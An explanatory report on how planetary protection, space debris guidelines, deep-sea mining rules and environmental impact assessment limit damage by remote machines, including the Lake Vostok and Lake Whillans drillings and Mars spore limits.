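# Limiting Environmental Damage by Autonomous Systems in Remote Places: Lessons from Planetary Protection, Space Debris Rules, Deep-Sea Mining and Impact Assessment

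## Why limits on remote machines have to be set in advance

Spacecraft, satellites and seabed vehicles can damage the places where they work. A lander can carry living bacteria to Mars, where biologists hope to look for native life. A dead satellite can explode and scatter fragments across a busy orbit, and a mining machine can strip animals off the ocean floor along with the ore. Four bodies of rules and practice are meant to limit such damage: planetary protection, space debris mitigation, the permit system for deep-sea mining, and environmental impact assessment (EIA). EIA is a procedure that predicts and reports an activity's environmental effects before an authority approves it. Engineers and regulators set most of the limits before the machine leaves because, once it has gone, its operators learn of events late, see little of them, and cannot send commands for part of the time.

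### Delays, narrow links and gaps in contact

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes some twelve and a half minutes to get there. Vandi Verma, a roboticist who works on the Mars rovers, told NASA that the one-way time varies between 4 and 22 minutes. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rovers for NASA, reports in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that Perseverance covered 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025, or roughly 1.6 metres a minute. If a driver on Earth saw a hazard in a camera image and immediately sent an order to stop, a rover moving at that pace would have travelled about 13 metres between taking the image and receiving the order if the planets were close, and more than 70 metres if they were far apart. Drivers therefore cannot brake for a rock or back out of soft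 sand as the wheels begin to sink. Instead, they study the terrain beforehand, sketch a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and transmit it for the rover to execute.

Seawater absorbs radio within centimetres. A vehicle on a cable can send live video to its pilots, but an untethered one has to communicate by sound. The main constraint is the low data rate rather than delay, since sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second and reaches the ship from a depth of 4,000 metres in under three seconds. *NemeSys* (2025), a paper on controlling underwater robots, reports that acoustic links typically carry less than 10,000 bits per second, and LinkQuest's *UWM4000 Specifications* list 3,200 for a commercial modem with a working range of 4,000 metres. At 3,200 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 42 minutes to send. The small research fleet in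 *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) sends 30 bytes every four seconds, so the same photograph would take about a day and a half.

The crew can only receive status reports and send a few short orders. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution says its deep-sea vehicle Sentry can report its state by sound and take a new task while on the bottom. Lindzey (2020) describes Sentry's operators shifting the survey pattern sideways and triggering the ascent at the end of a dive. An engineer working with the vehicle told Nautilus Live (2024) that the team has to find software faults from "tiny acoustic packets". The crew cannot use such a link to watch the seabed and decide, patch by patch, where the vehicle may touch down.

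Satellites in low orbit are closer still and have fast radio links, but only while a ground station is in view. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) calculates that a satellite with an orbit of about 95 minutes gets about 5 minutes of usable contact per pass. The next pass over a station may be several orbits away. *OrbitChain* (2025) simulated five satellite constellations over 24 hours with ten ground stations, all in densely populated areas, and found that more than half of the waits for the next contact lasted an hour or longer. Operators can shorten the waits by paying for more stations or better-placed ones. Relay satellites can eliminate the waits, but the relays now in low orbit carry at most 9,600 bits per second, according to NASA's survey of ground systems for small satellites. If the pressure in a fuel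 tank starts to climb between passes, an operator without a relay cannot shut a valve until the next contact.

Operators can still make many decisions remotely. A sensible test, given by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *AI for Science in Space*, is to compare the time available for a decision with the time it takes to get outside help. Ground teams can supervise an experiment in orbit that changes slowly. But much environmental damage is fast and permanent. A tank bursts in an instant, and a contaminated wheel does its harm as soon as it touches wet soil. Safeguards against these events have to be built into the hardware, the plan or the software beforehand.

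### Collateral damage, automation and autonomy

Collateral damage here means unintended environmental harm that a machine causes while carrying out its task. For example, a seabed collector's task is to pick up polymetallic nodules, the metal-rich lumps that lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. The loss of the animals that live on the nodules is collateral damage.

How much of that damage a designer can foresee depends on who decides what the machine does next. Wang and colleagues use "automation" to mean carrying out defined procedures, which may include feedback, branches and error recovery. A machine is autonomous when people delegate decisions to it within set objectives and constraints. Rover drivers use both, as JPL's *Mars in a Minute* (2024) explains. On difficult ground they send exact moves, such as five metres forward and then a right turn of 90 degrees. Where the ground looks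 safe, they choose a rock and let the rover find its own way there.

Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, a spacecraft does nothing on its own except switch to a safe mode when a reading goes out of range. At level 3, it handles faults and risks on its own but still submits mission plans to ground controllers for approval. At level 5, it sets its own mission parameters and plans, and ground controllers check on it occasionally.

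Computer scientists often apply a stricter test. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes it from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who say a machine lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that standard, a rover that avoids rocks with hand-written rules has little autonomy, even though no human picks its path. Both senses matter for limiting damage, because delegation takes the human out of the individual decision and learning makes the decision harder to predict from the design.

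An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes agents that only follow predefined workflows, which may need little oversight, from agents that act independently, which may need much stricter verification and monitoring.

### Four bodies of rules

Planetary protection rests on Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The article obliges states to explore other bodies in a way that avoids their "harmful contamination", and to avoid adverse changes on Earth from extraterrestrial matter. States must also pay due regard to each other's interests, and consult before any activity that they have reason to believe could interfere harmfully with the work of others. These duties bind the states that have ratified the treaty, and the National Academies note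 that in the United States it became the "law of the land". But the article does not define harmful contamination or set a numerical limit for it.

The figures come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body that passed resolutions on the subject as early as 1964. COSPAR (2026) calls its policy a voluntary and "non-legally binding" standard. *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy*, a paper by panel members Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues (2026), adds that the guidelines have global support. Their purpose is only to protect the scientific study of life's origins and to protect Earth from whatever a returning spacecraft may bring back. COSPAR states that the policy does not cover the Moon and other bodies for their own sake. *Beyond Planetary Protection*, a legal study of Article IX, points out that the treaty predates the environmental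 movement and finds only a "kernel of environmental concern" in it.

Space debris guidelines are meant to keep two regions around Earth usable: low orbit up to 2,000 kilometres and a band around the geostationary orbit at 35,786 kilometres. The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), a forum of thirteen space agencies that includes those of the United States, Russia, China, India and Europe, first issued them in 2002 and most recently revised them in January 2025. They became the basis for a set of United Nations guidelines, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2007. Neither set is binding. Organisations are "encouraged" to use the IADC guidelines when they set mission requirements (IADC, 2025).

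The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982 and in force since November 1994, governs deep-sea mining beyond national jurisdiction. It declares the seabed there, known as the Area, to be the common heritage of humankind, and makes the International Seabed Authority (ISA) responsible for regulating all mineral activities in the Area and protecting the marine environment from their harmful effects. The convention binds its parties, which do not include the United States. The ISA has adopted rules for exploration, beginning with nodules in 2000, but none yet for commercial mining. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) reports that members were still negotiating the draft mining rules in July 2026.

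Impact assessment is a general duty to predict a project's effects before deciding whether to approve it, and does not protect any particular place. The United States introduced it with the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, and most countries now have similar legislation. Treaties extend the duty beyond national territory. The Espoo Convention of 1991 applies it to projects with effects across borders, the Madrid Protocol of the same year to Antarctica, and Article 206 of the Law of the Sea Convention to activities that may seriously pollute or harm the sea. These laws are binding, but mainly on procedure. The authority must see the predicted effects compared with a baseline, such as the state of the site beforehand, but in most systems it may still approve a harmful project.

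### Thresholds, proxies and legal force

A threshold is a stated value that a measured or calculated quantity must not cross. For example, COSPAR limits a Mars lander to an average of 300 bacterial spores per square metre, and the IADC limits a retired satellite to 25 years in low orbit. Nobody can count spoiled experiments or future collisions before launch, so engineers use spore counts and orbital lifetimes as proxies, quantities that stand in for the harm.

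A proxy can be badly chosen. For the icy moons of the outer planets, COSPAR used to treat liquid water as the sign that Earth organisms might multiply. Its new policy instead uses a temperature limit of −28°C, because some brines stay liquid below −40°C but have too little available water for any known organism. The old proxy therefore indicated a risk in places where nothing from Earth could grow. The opposite mistake, where a proxy stays low while harm continues, is worse and harder to notice from a distance.

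A threshold also needs a response, set in advance, for when it is crossed. When the ISA discussed its planned environmental threshold values in July 2026, its African members asked for them to be tied to monitoring requirements, levels that trigger action, and mandatory responses, up to the suspension of mining.

A threshold can be set in binding law or in a voluntary guideline. Breaking the law has legal consequences, while a party that ignores a guideline risks its reputation and perhaps the goodwill of its partners. In the four regimes, rules are rarely both precise and legally binding. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty is binding but contains no numerical limits; those come from the voluntary guidelines of COSPAR and the IADC. The seabed regime is binding, but its threshold values are still being developed. Impact assessment law requires a study but mostly does not specify how much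 harm is allowed.

Guidelines have more force when whoever controls the launch adopts them. NASA's planetary protection requirements for robotic missions took effect in September 2021 (NASA, 2026), and projects inside the agency have to meet them. France has a technical regulation under its space operations law, and the IADC consulted that regulation for its own guidelines. Such national rules apply to private companies because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for those companies' activities in space.

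### Rules for plans, machines that choose

These rules were written mostly for machines that follow a human plan. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires consultation over an activity "planned" by a state or its nationals. The IADC guidelines apply to mission planning, design and operation. COSPAR sorts Moon landings by their "nominal mission profile". A mission whose profile avoids the poles and the permanently shadowed craters has to document its propellant residues and other volatile organic matter. If the profile includes those areas, the mission must provide a complete inventory of the organic materials on board above one kilogram.

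On Mars, how clean a rover must be depends on where it will go. COSPAR has a stricter class for "special regions", places where organisms from Earth might be able to multiply. If a rover is to enter one, its builders must bring the whole landed system down to 30 spores on its surfaces, or else sterilise the parts that will touch the region and keep them clean until then. They can only do this on Earth, so a less sterile rover keeps its classification only while it stays out of special regions. Human drivers who set every waypoint can keep it out. A rover that chooses its own route needs the boundary in its memory, and somebody has to draw that boundary from orbital data before knowing what the ground is like.

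This arrangement can still work when an AI does the planning. In December 2025 Perseverance made two drives along waypoints that Anthropic's Claude models had generated. The planning took place on Earth, so engineers could inspect the finished plan before transmitting it. They ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. When the planner is on board, people cannot inspect each plan before the machine carries it out, so a reviewer has to judge in advance the whole range of plans it might produce.

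The existing rules allow for departures from the plan. COSPAR's limits on the chance that an orbiter hits Mars cover abnormal as well as normal flight, and the IADC wants the probability of an accidental explosion during operations kept below one in a thousand. Both treat a departure as a breakdown, but a machine in working order can also depart from the plan, for example by picking a different route because the view ahead looks promising. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing valves, whereas the odds of a change of route depend on terrain that nobody has seen and, if the machine learned its behaviour, on its training.

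Letting a machine make decisions on the spot can also reduce damage. Impossible Metals, which builds nodule collectors, announced a test of its autonomous Eureka III vehicle at about 4,200 metres for January 2026, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *Impossible Metals Collaborates with BGR to Test Hovering Selective Harvesting Robot*. New Atlas reports that the company's design uses cameras and AI to detect nodules with visible life on them so that the vehicle can avoid them. A route planned on shore could not do this, because nobody there knows which nodules carry a sponge. But the vehicle can spare only the life its cameras detect, and the crew cannot check each pick over a link that carries a few thousand bits per second. The company and its regulator would therefore have to agree before the dive on how many missed detections are acceptable.

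## Environmental impact assessment: predicting damage before permission is given

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental consequences of a major project before they build, fund or approve it. If an agency expects significant effects, it must publish an environmental impact statement that describes them, compares alternatives and identifies any unavoidable harm. The agency may then choose any of the alternatives, including the most harmful one. The later systems for Antarctica and the high seas follow much the same steps and leave the final choice to the state in charge.

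### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a research institute wants to put an automatic weather station with a diesel generator on an uninhabited island where seabirds nest. Engineers will visit once a year. The first step, screening, determines whether the plan needs a full study. US agencies exempt categories of routine work, write a short assessment if they are unsure, and go straight to a full impact statement if they expect significant effects. The next step, scoping, determines which effects to study. On the island these would include fuel leaks, noise near the nests and rats arriving with the cargo. Omissions at this stage matter because nobody predicts or monitors an effect that is outside the scope.

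The baseline can be the state of the island before the station arrives or the state it would have reached without the station, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose 1,000 pairs of birds nest there now, but the colony is already shrinking by 20 pairs a year, so 900 would remain after five years without a station. If only 850 remain with the station, the loss is 150 pairs against the first baseline and 50 against the second. Only the second baseline isolates the station's effect, but nobody can observe it, so assessors have to estimate it from earlier counts or from a similar island with no station, as seabed contractors must before they test a mining machine. A single survey cannot show a trend, yet Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, lists "snapshot" surveys among the usual foundations for predictions about aquatic life.

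The assessors also compare the proposal with other ways of achieving its purpose, such as solar panels, a site away from the nests, or satellite measurements. One option is no action, in which the institute builds nothing. Including it reminds the authority that it can refuse, and its predicted outcome provides the second kind of baseline, which some methods for limiting an AI agent's side effects also use. If the institute words its purpose narrowly, for example as running a diesel station on this particular island, no alternative can achieve it.

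For each option, the assessors predict the effects using models, experiments, similar projects or expert judgement. A useful prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "no more than 20 pairs will abandon their nests in the first season". "Some disturbance may occur" is too vague to test. The assessors then judge whether each effect is significant, considering its size, extent, duration, probability and reversibility. This is partly a value judgement, since losing 50 pairs of a common gull may be acceptable when losing as many of a rare petrel is not.

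Mitigation follows an order of preference. The institute should first try to avoid the harm, for example by building away from the nests. If it cannot, it should reduce the harm, perhaps by landing cargo outside the breeding season. The third option is restoration, such as cleaning up spilled fuel, and the last resort is an offset, such as paying to clear rats from another island. In many remote places the last two options barely exist. Nobody can remove bacteria from a lake under kilometres of ice, and protecting another lake would not replace an ecosystem found nowhere else. Operators there depend on avoidance and reduction, which they have to design in before work starts.

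The authority then decides, usually attaching conditions. Follow-up compares the actual effects with the predicted ones and checks that the mitigation works. Storey's *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA* describes both as elements of follow-up under Canada's 1992 assessment act. On the island, the engineers might discover only at their annual visit that the generator had driven the birds away months earlier. To act sooner, they would need a camera on the nests and a way to switch the generator off remotely.

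### Matching scrutiny to expected damage

A full study of every small project would be wasteful, so assessment systems tie the amount of scrutiny to the expected damage. Annex I of the Madrid Protocol, formally the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, sets three tiers around the phrase "a minor or transitory impact". If a state expects less than that, it can let the activity go ahead after a purely national review, according to *Environmental Protocol Training* (2014) by COMNAP, the council of national Antarctic programmes. If it expects a minor or transitory impact, it must prepare an Initial Environmental Evaluation, which must consider alternatives. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Environmental impact assessment key steps* allows at least five months for assessing and authorising one.

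Any greater impact requires a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation. The state circulates a draft to the other treaty parties, whose environmental committee discusses it. The state must address their comments in the final version and circulate it at least 60 days before work begins. The evaluation must describe the present environment and predict its future state without the activity, so it contains both kinds of baseline.

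The protocol does not define "minor" or "transitory". Read literally, "minor or transitory" allows a severe effect to stay in the middle tier if it is brief. The state responsible for the activity initially classifies it and makes the final decision after hearing the comments, and other parties cannot veto that decision.

The agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ), in force since January 2026, sets two thresholds, and the first uses the Antarctic phrase. A state must screen a planned activity if its effect on the sea could be more than "minor or transitory", or if scientists know too little to predict the effect (IUCN, 2026). It must then do a full assessment if the screening indicates that the activity might cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. SPREP (2025), the Pacific islands' environment programme, gives submarine cables and oil and gas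 exploration as examples of activities the rules could cover.

The clause about unknown effects matters for new kinds of machine because a developer cannot avoid screening by pointing out that nobody has found any harm. Unknown effects are enough to trigger screening, but the state needs reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm is possible before it can require a full assessment. A machine whose effects are poorly understood could therefore avoid the full assessment for lack of evidence. Lyons (2024) lists the information that states are expected to gather, including the technology, how the operator will use it, and how much about its effects is unknown. When Lyons wrote, the agreement's scientific body had not yet produced guidance on the thresholds.

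The agreement also has an exception for activities that states have already assessed under another body's rules (discussed in Craik, 2025). According to Harvard University's *Environmental Impact Assessment*, the state must still publish the assessment, and must monitor the activity if the other rules did not require monitoring. Article 34 of the *2023 BBNJ Agreement* goes further than NEPA. It allows a state to authorise an activity only after determining that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant adverse impacts. However, the state that wants the activity makes this determination itself.

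### Drilling into Lake Vostok

Lake Vostok lies beneath about 3,750 metres of ice in East Antarctica, which has sealed it off from the surface for at least a million years. Drillers at Russia's Vostok station, directly above the lake, had been extracting old ice to study past climates, and by January 1998 their borehole ended about 130 metres above the water. Below 500 metres the weight of the ice squeezes an empty hole shut, so they had filled it with a mixture of kerosene and Freon. That year the international Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research recommended that drilling halt until Russia had a clean way to drill the last stretch. By 2010 the hole held around 65 cubic metres of the fluid, which contained thousands of bacteria per millilitre.

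The final comprehensive evaluation, the Russian Antarctic Expedition's *Water Sampling of the Subglacial Lake Vostok* (2010), describes the chosen method. The drillers would keep the pressure of the fluid below that of the lake, so that when the drill broke through, water would rise a few tens of metres up the hole and push the fluid ahead of it. The water would freeze, and the crew would later drill out the ice. For roughly the last 25 metres, the expedition promised two more safeguards. A layer of silicone oil would separate the kerosene from the lake, and a thermal drill, which melts its way down, would act as a valve when it reached the water.

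The treaty parties' environmental committee had made six criticisms of a draft in 2003, including that it treated alternatives inadequately and needed contingency plans. In the final version, the expedition rejected hot-water drilling, arguing that it would need several megawatts of power and boil the lake's microbes. It rejected the option of taking no action because research on the lake would practically stop. The main emergency it foresaw was a breakthrough into the lake before the silicone was in place. It expected this to contaminate only a 10-centimetre layer inside the borehole, a figure taken from a Danish hole in Greenland that had struck water by accident. The expedition concluded that the overall impact would be no more than minor if the crew took all the planned mitigation measures.

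The last aircraft of the 2011–12 season was due to leave by 6 February 2012, and cable trouble had delayed drilling by a week in January. By the end of the month the drillers had reached 3,760 metres and could have hit water at any time. Lukin and Vasiliev (2014), in *Technological aspects of the final phase of drilling borehole 5G*, write that switching to the thermal drill and adding the silicone would have taken at least two or three days. The team did neither and kept using its ordinary electromechanical drill, which reached the lake on 5 February. The operators reversed the winch within four seconds. About 1.5 cubic metres of drilling fluid spilled over the top of the hole into collecting pans.

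The water rose much further than predicted, although early public reports suggested that the plan had worked. A Russian announcement, *Window Open to the Unknown World of Subglacial Lake Vostok*, put the rise at the predicted 30 to 40 metres, and National Geographic (2012) reported that the team had used a hot-water drill for the last few metres to protect the lake. Lukin and Vasiliev's team took measurements later that month and calculated a rise of 592.6 metres. *Formation of clathrate hydrates of hydrochlorofluorocarbon 141b in the deep borehole* (Manakov, Ildyakov and colleagues, 2017) gives a lower figure of 384 metres, based on re-drilling a year later, which is still about ten times the forecast. Lukin and Vasiliev think that fluid escaped through a fracture in the ice and made room for the water. Manakov and colleagues argue that even a full column of fluid was too light to balance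 the lake's pressure, so denser water kept replacing it.

Both teams conclude that no fluid entered the lake, because the pressure drove it upwards and it is lighter than water. This inference is reasonable, but nobody checked it with measurements in the lake. The samples were certainly contaminated. *Chemical characteristics of the ice cores obtained after the first unsealing* (Alekhina, Ekaykin and colleagues, 2017) reports at least 16.7 milligrams of drilling fluid per litre in the first refrozen lake water, which made the water's real chemistry extremely hard to determine. The expedition had also argued that any bacteria reaching the lake would soon die in its oxygen-rich water, but the National Academies warned that the growth of "a small subset of contaminating cells cannot be precluded".

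The Russian team drilled into the lake again in January 2015. This time the water rose 61 metres, close to the estimate, but it mixed with fluid in the hole and formed a solid plug of kerosene, ice and a compound of Freon and water. The plug was about 10 metres long and blocked the way to the lake. Manakov and colleagues note that researchers had identified the same compound in 2007 in a borehole at Kohnen station in Queen Maud Land. The expedition's 2010 evaluation cites German drilling in Queen Maud Land as support for its method.

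### The cleaner method at Lake Whillans

In January 2013 a US team drilled through about 800 metres of ice into Subglacial Lake Whillans in West Antarctica. The drill used hot water made from snow, so there was no kerosene in the hole. *Environmentally clean access to Antarctic subglacial aquatic environments* (Michaud, Vick-Majors and colleagues, 2020), written by members of the project, describes the system. The water passed through filters with pores as small as 0.2 micrometres, then under ultraviolet lamps, and then through heaters at about 90°C. The team had tested the system in a laboratory and, a month earlier, on an ice shelf where 56 metres of ice covered the sea.

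The US National Research Council had suggested a target of about 100 cells per millilitre for drilling water. At the three sites where the team used the system, the water contained 40 to 361 cells per millilitre, compared with 130,000 in Lake Whillans. The highest count exceeded the target but met the council's looser limit of a few hundred. The counts were low partly because the Antarctic snow was already clean. The treatment removed between 16% and 97% of the cells, depending on the sample.

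The team also used pressure to keep borehole water out of the lake. An hour before the expected breakthrough, it pumped the water in the hole down to about 30 metres below the level that would balance the lake's pressure. When the drill broke through, lake water rose 28 metres in less than a minute.

The Whillans drilling does not disprove the Russian objection to hot water, because the ice at Vostok is more than four times as thick and the hole would need far more heat. But the Whillans team had a proxy with a numerical target and could measure it during drilling, early enough to stop. The main safeguards at Vostok were equipment and a procedure, and the crew went ahead without two of these safeguards when time ran short.

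### How often the predictions come true

Few researchers have compared predictions with outcomes across many projects. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), refers to "a handful of studies". One of the best known is R.C. Buckley's 1991 audit. According to *Who's assessing the assessments* in Canadian Consulting Engineer, Buckley reviewed 181 Australian impact statements and found their predictions less than 50% accurate.

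A British audit reached a more favourable result. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check 488 predictions and judged 383 of those, or 79%, to be accurate or nearly accurate. Of all 865 predictions, 44% were accurate or nearly accurate, 12% were inaccurate, and 44% could not be checked. The 79% is not directly comparable with Buckley's figure, partly because it includes predictions that were only nearly accurate.

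Accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. Read (1994), in *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component*, compared the impact statement for the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia with ten years of wildlife monitoring. The statement had listed more than 95% of the bird, reptile and amphibian species that were later found. It was less accurate for mammals, whose populations there are sparse and prone to sudden increases. Predicting which species live at a site is easier than predicting what a mine will do to them, so this result is little evidence that forecasts of damage are accurate. Read also found that the initial field survey had little value, while the review of existing literature was essential. Assessors of an unexplored seabed or an ice-covered lake have much less literature to review.

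The lack of monitoring is a more basic problem than the error rate. An audit of artificial waterways in Western Australia by Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders (1992), in *Environmental auditing*, found encouraging levels of accuracy and compliance but could not test many predictions because nobody had collected the data. Lincoln Smith observed in 1991 that scientists usually had to predict impacts on aquatic life without testing the predictions afterwards. For this reason, the ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in *Canadian Consulting Engineer*, called ecological assessment "useless as a mechanism for environmental regulation". Her judgment is too strong for projects where the British auditors could visit the site, but it is closer to the truth for remote projects, where checking a prediction may take a second expedition.

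### Whether a duty to assess changes decisions

Even an accurate prediction reduces damage only if somebody acts on it. *High level Antarctic EIA under the Madrid Protocol* (Hemmings and Kriwoken, 2010) reviewed all 19 comprehensive evaluations that states had produced by then. None appeared to have led to a substantial change in the activity, let alone its cancellation. Hemmings and Kriwoken suspect that states often carried out the evaluations for administrative and diplomatic reasons rather than environmental ones, but they credit the process with raising the standard of environmental care in Antarctica.

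Defenders of assessment can reply that such a count misses the changes planners make before they publish. An engineer who knows that foreign experts will read the draft may drop the worst option at the start. This is plausible but hard to prove from the published documents, which contain few traces of discarded designs. At Vostok, questions from abroad prompted further study of the ice and the drilling fluid, but the basic method remained the one Russian engineers had developed by 2000.

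In the United States, lawsuits gave the procedure much of its force. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones. Opponents of a project could therefore sue over omissions in an agency's study, but not over its choice of a harmful option. If they won, a judge could cancel the approval until the agency redid the work. Supporters of the law thought this threat gave agencies a reason to take environmental harm seriously. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* argues instead that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects".

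The Supreme Court weakened that tool in May 2025 in the Seven County case, which concerned a proposed 88-mile freight railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. In 2023 an appeals court had thrown out the federal approval because the impact statement did not say enough about the additional oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), agencies do not have to assess the effects of separate projects that the proposed one might lead to, and courts must give agencies substantial deference. A project also no longer automatically loses its approval because its impact statement is flawed, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

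Five justices joined the main opinion, which describes NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*. The other three agreed only with the result, on the narrower ground that the railway regulator had no power to reject the line over what others might do with the oil. An agency still has to study a project's own effects, even distant or delayed ones, such as sediment that drifts out of the work area. But under the majority's reasoning, an agency that licenses one test vehicle would probably not have to study the commercial fleet that might follow, if the fleet needed its own approval. Each application could then look harmless by itself, and the operator would already have built and tested the machines by the time an agency studied the combined damage.

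## Planetary protection: turning a contamination risk into a count of spores

Planetary protection limits one particular harm, the spoiling of a future search for life, whereas impact assessment law mostly leaves an authority free to accept the harm that a study predicts. COSPAR has replaced that one harm in stages with things that people can estimate or count before launch. A mission's destination and type determine its category, and the stricter categories set a maximum probability of contamination. For Mars landers, COSPAR has converted that probability into a limit on the number of bacterial spores. Technicians estimate how many spores are present by taking swabs and growing the samples on plates of nutrient jelly.

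### Five categories and the special regions of Mars

COSPAR places a mission in one of five categories according to how much the target could reveal about the origin of life and whether the spacecraft will touch it.

| Category | Missions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Almost none |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where the chance of contamination is remote, such as Venus, the Moon or a comet | Short reports on the flight plan and on where the hardware ends up |
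| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | Cleanroom assembly and a limit on the chance of a crash or of contamination |
| IV | Landers on the same bodies | Counting and reducing the microbes on board, and listing the organic materials |
| V | Any mission that brings material back to Earth | For Mars samples, sealed containment; for Moon samples, nothing beyond the duties of the outward flight |

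Whether a mission falls in Category II or a stricter category depends on whether the chance of contamination is "remote" or "significant". The chance is remote if Earth organisms could not survive and multiply anywhere on the body, or if they are very unlikely to reach any place where they could. It is significant if such places exist and some plausible mechanism could carry organisms to them.

Under Category V, if a container of Martian samples seems to have leaked and nobody can sterilise it, the spacecraft must not return to the Earth or the Moon, even if that means losing the samples.

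Mars landers are classed as IVa if they carry no instruments for finding living organisms, IVb if they do, and IVc if they investigate special regions, where organisms from Earth could multiply. In practice, a special region must be warmer than −28°C and have a water activity above 0.5 at the same time. Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a material divided by that of pure water, so pure water has a value of 1 and very dry soil a value near zero. Both limits are somewhat lower than the lowest values at which biologists have reported growth.

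COSPAR also counts any site with a high potential for living Martian organisms as a special region, but has so far identified none that meet this criterion. A spacecraft can itself create a special region, for example by melting buried ice with a warm power source. Experts judge such cases individually. The forbidden area for a rover that picks its own route could therefore include ground that was not a special region until the rover arrived.

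### The Coleman-Sagan formula

In 1965 the physicist Sidney Coleman and the astronomer Carl Sagan published a way to estimate the risk. Brener and Cockell (2025), in *Rethinking planetary protection*, describe it as still the most common method. It multiplies a number of organisms by a chain of fractions:

P(contamination) = N × R × P(impact) × P(surface) × P(release) × P(growth)

N is the number of microorganisms on the spacecraft at the start, and R is the fraction that survives cleaning and flight conditions. The remaining terms are the probabilities that the spacecraft hits the planet, that the organisms reach the surface, that they escape from the hardware, and that they grow.

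Suppose a lander starts with 300,000 organisms and 1 in 100 survives the journey, leaving 3,000. The lander is certain to arrive, so the impact and surface terms are both 1. If 1 organism in 1,000 gets out of the hardware, three reach the Martian environment. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of growing, the product is 3 in 100,000. If the true chance of growth were 1 in 1,000, the product would be a hundred times larger, and counting the original organisms more carefully would not reveal the error.

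The product is the expected number of organisms that grow. It is close to the probability of contamination only when it is small and the organisms' fates are largely independent.

The formula estimates risk but cannot determine how much is acceptable. COSPAR sets a general limit of 1 in 1,000 and a stricter one of 1 in 10,000 for icy worlds. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) traces the stricter figure to a 1964 COSPAR resolution, which came before the formula was published.

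Both limits apply to a "period of biological exploration", during which scientists expect to be looking for native life. This period lasts 50 years from launch for Mars and 1,000 years from the start of this century for icy worlds. COSPAR says the periods differ because missions to Mars are likely to be more frequent. Mars should get many missions within a few decades, whereas biologists may wait centuries to study a moon of Uranus closely.

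Brener and Cockell describe the 1 in 1,000 limit as applying to each mission. On that reading, a hundred missions that each just met the limit would together have nearly a 10% chance of contaminating Mars.

### What a Mars lander may carry

Early Mars missions had to show a low probability of contamination. Agencies later replaced this requirement with limits on the number of microbes. In *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest*, Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues (2019) call these limits easier to implement. An engineer can plan cleaning around a number of spores per square metre. COSPAR says the spore limits themselves came from calculations that used a 1 in 10,000 probability of suitable growth conditions on Mars.

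The 2026 policy sets three limits for a Category IVa lander:

- an average of no more than 300 spores per square metre of surface
- no more than 300,000 spores on all surfaces together
- no more than 500,000 spores in total, including those between bolted parts and inside materials such as paint, glue and foam.

The first two limits allow the same number of spores on a lander with 1,000 square metres of surface, where 300 per square metre comes to 300,000. The density limit allows a lander with 400 square metres only 120,000 spores on its surface. One with 2,000 square metres must average no more than 150 per square metre to stay within 300,000. Under the overall limit, a lander with the full 300,000 on its surface may carry another 200,000 in joints and materials.

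The surface limit of 30 spores for landers that enter a special region also applies to landers that look for living organisms. It comes from reducing the number of living organisms by a factor of 10,000 on a spacecraft that already meets the 300,000-spore limit. The sensitivity of the instruments can also determine the limit. Builders of these landers may likewise sterilise only the parts that collect and analyse samples, if they keep those parts clean.

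Builders of orbiters can either meet the lander limits or show that the probability of hitting Mars is at most 1% in the first 20 years after launch and at most 5% in the following 30. The second option reduces the probability of impact in the formula instead of the number of organisms. An orbiter approved this way may carry far more spores than a lander, with up to about a 6% chance of delivering them to Mars within 50 years. Because an orbiter can't steer after it stops working, the mission has to choose an orbit where it will stay up without steering.

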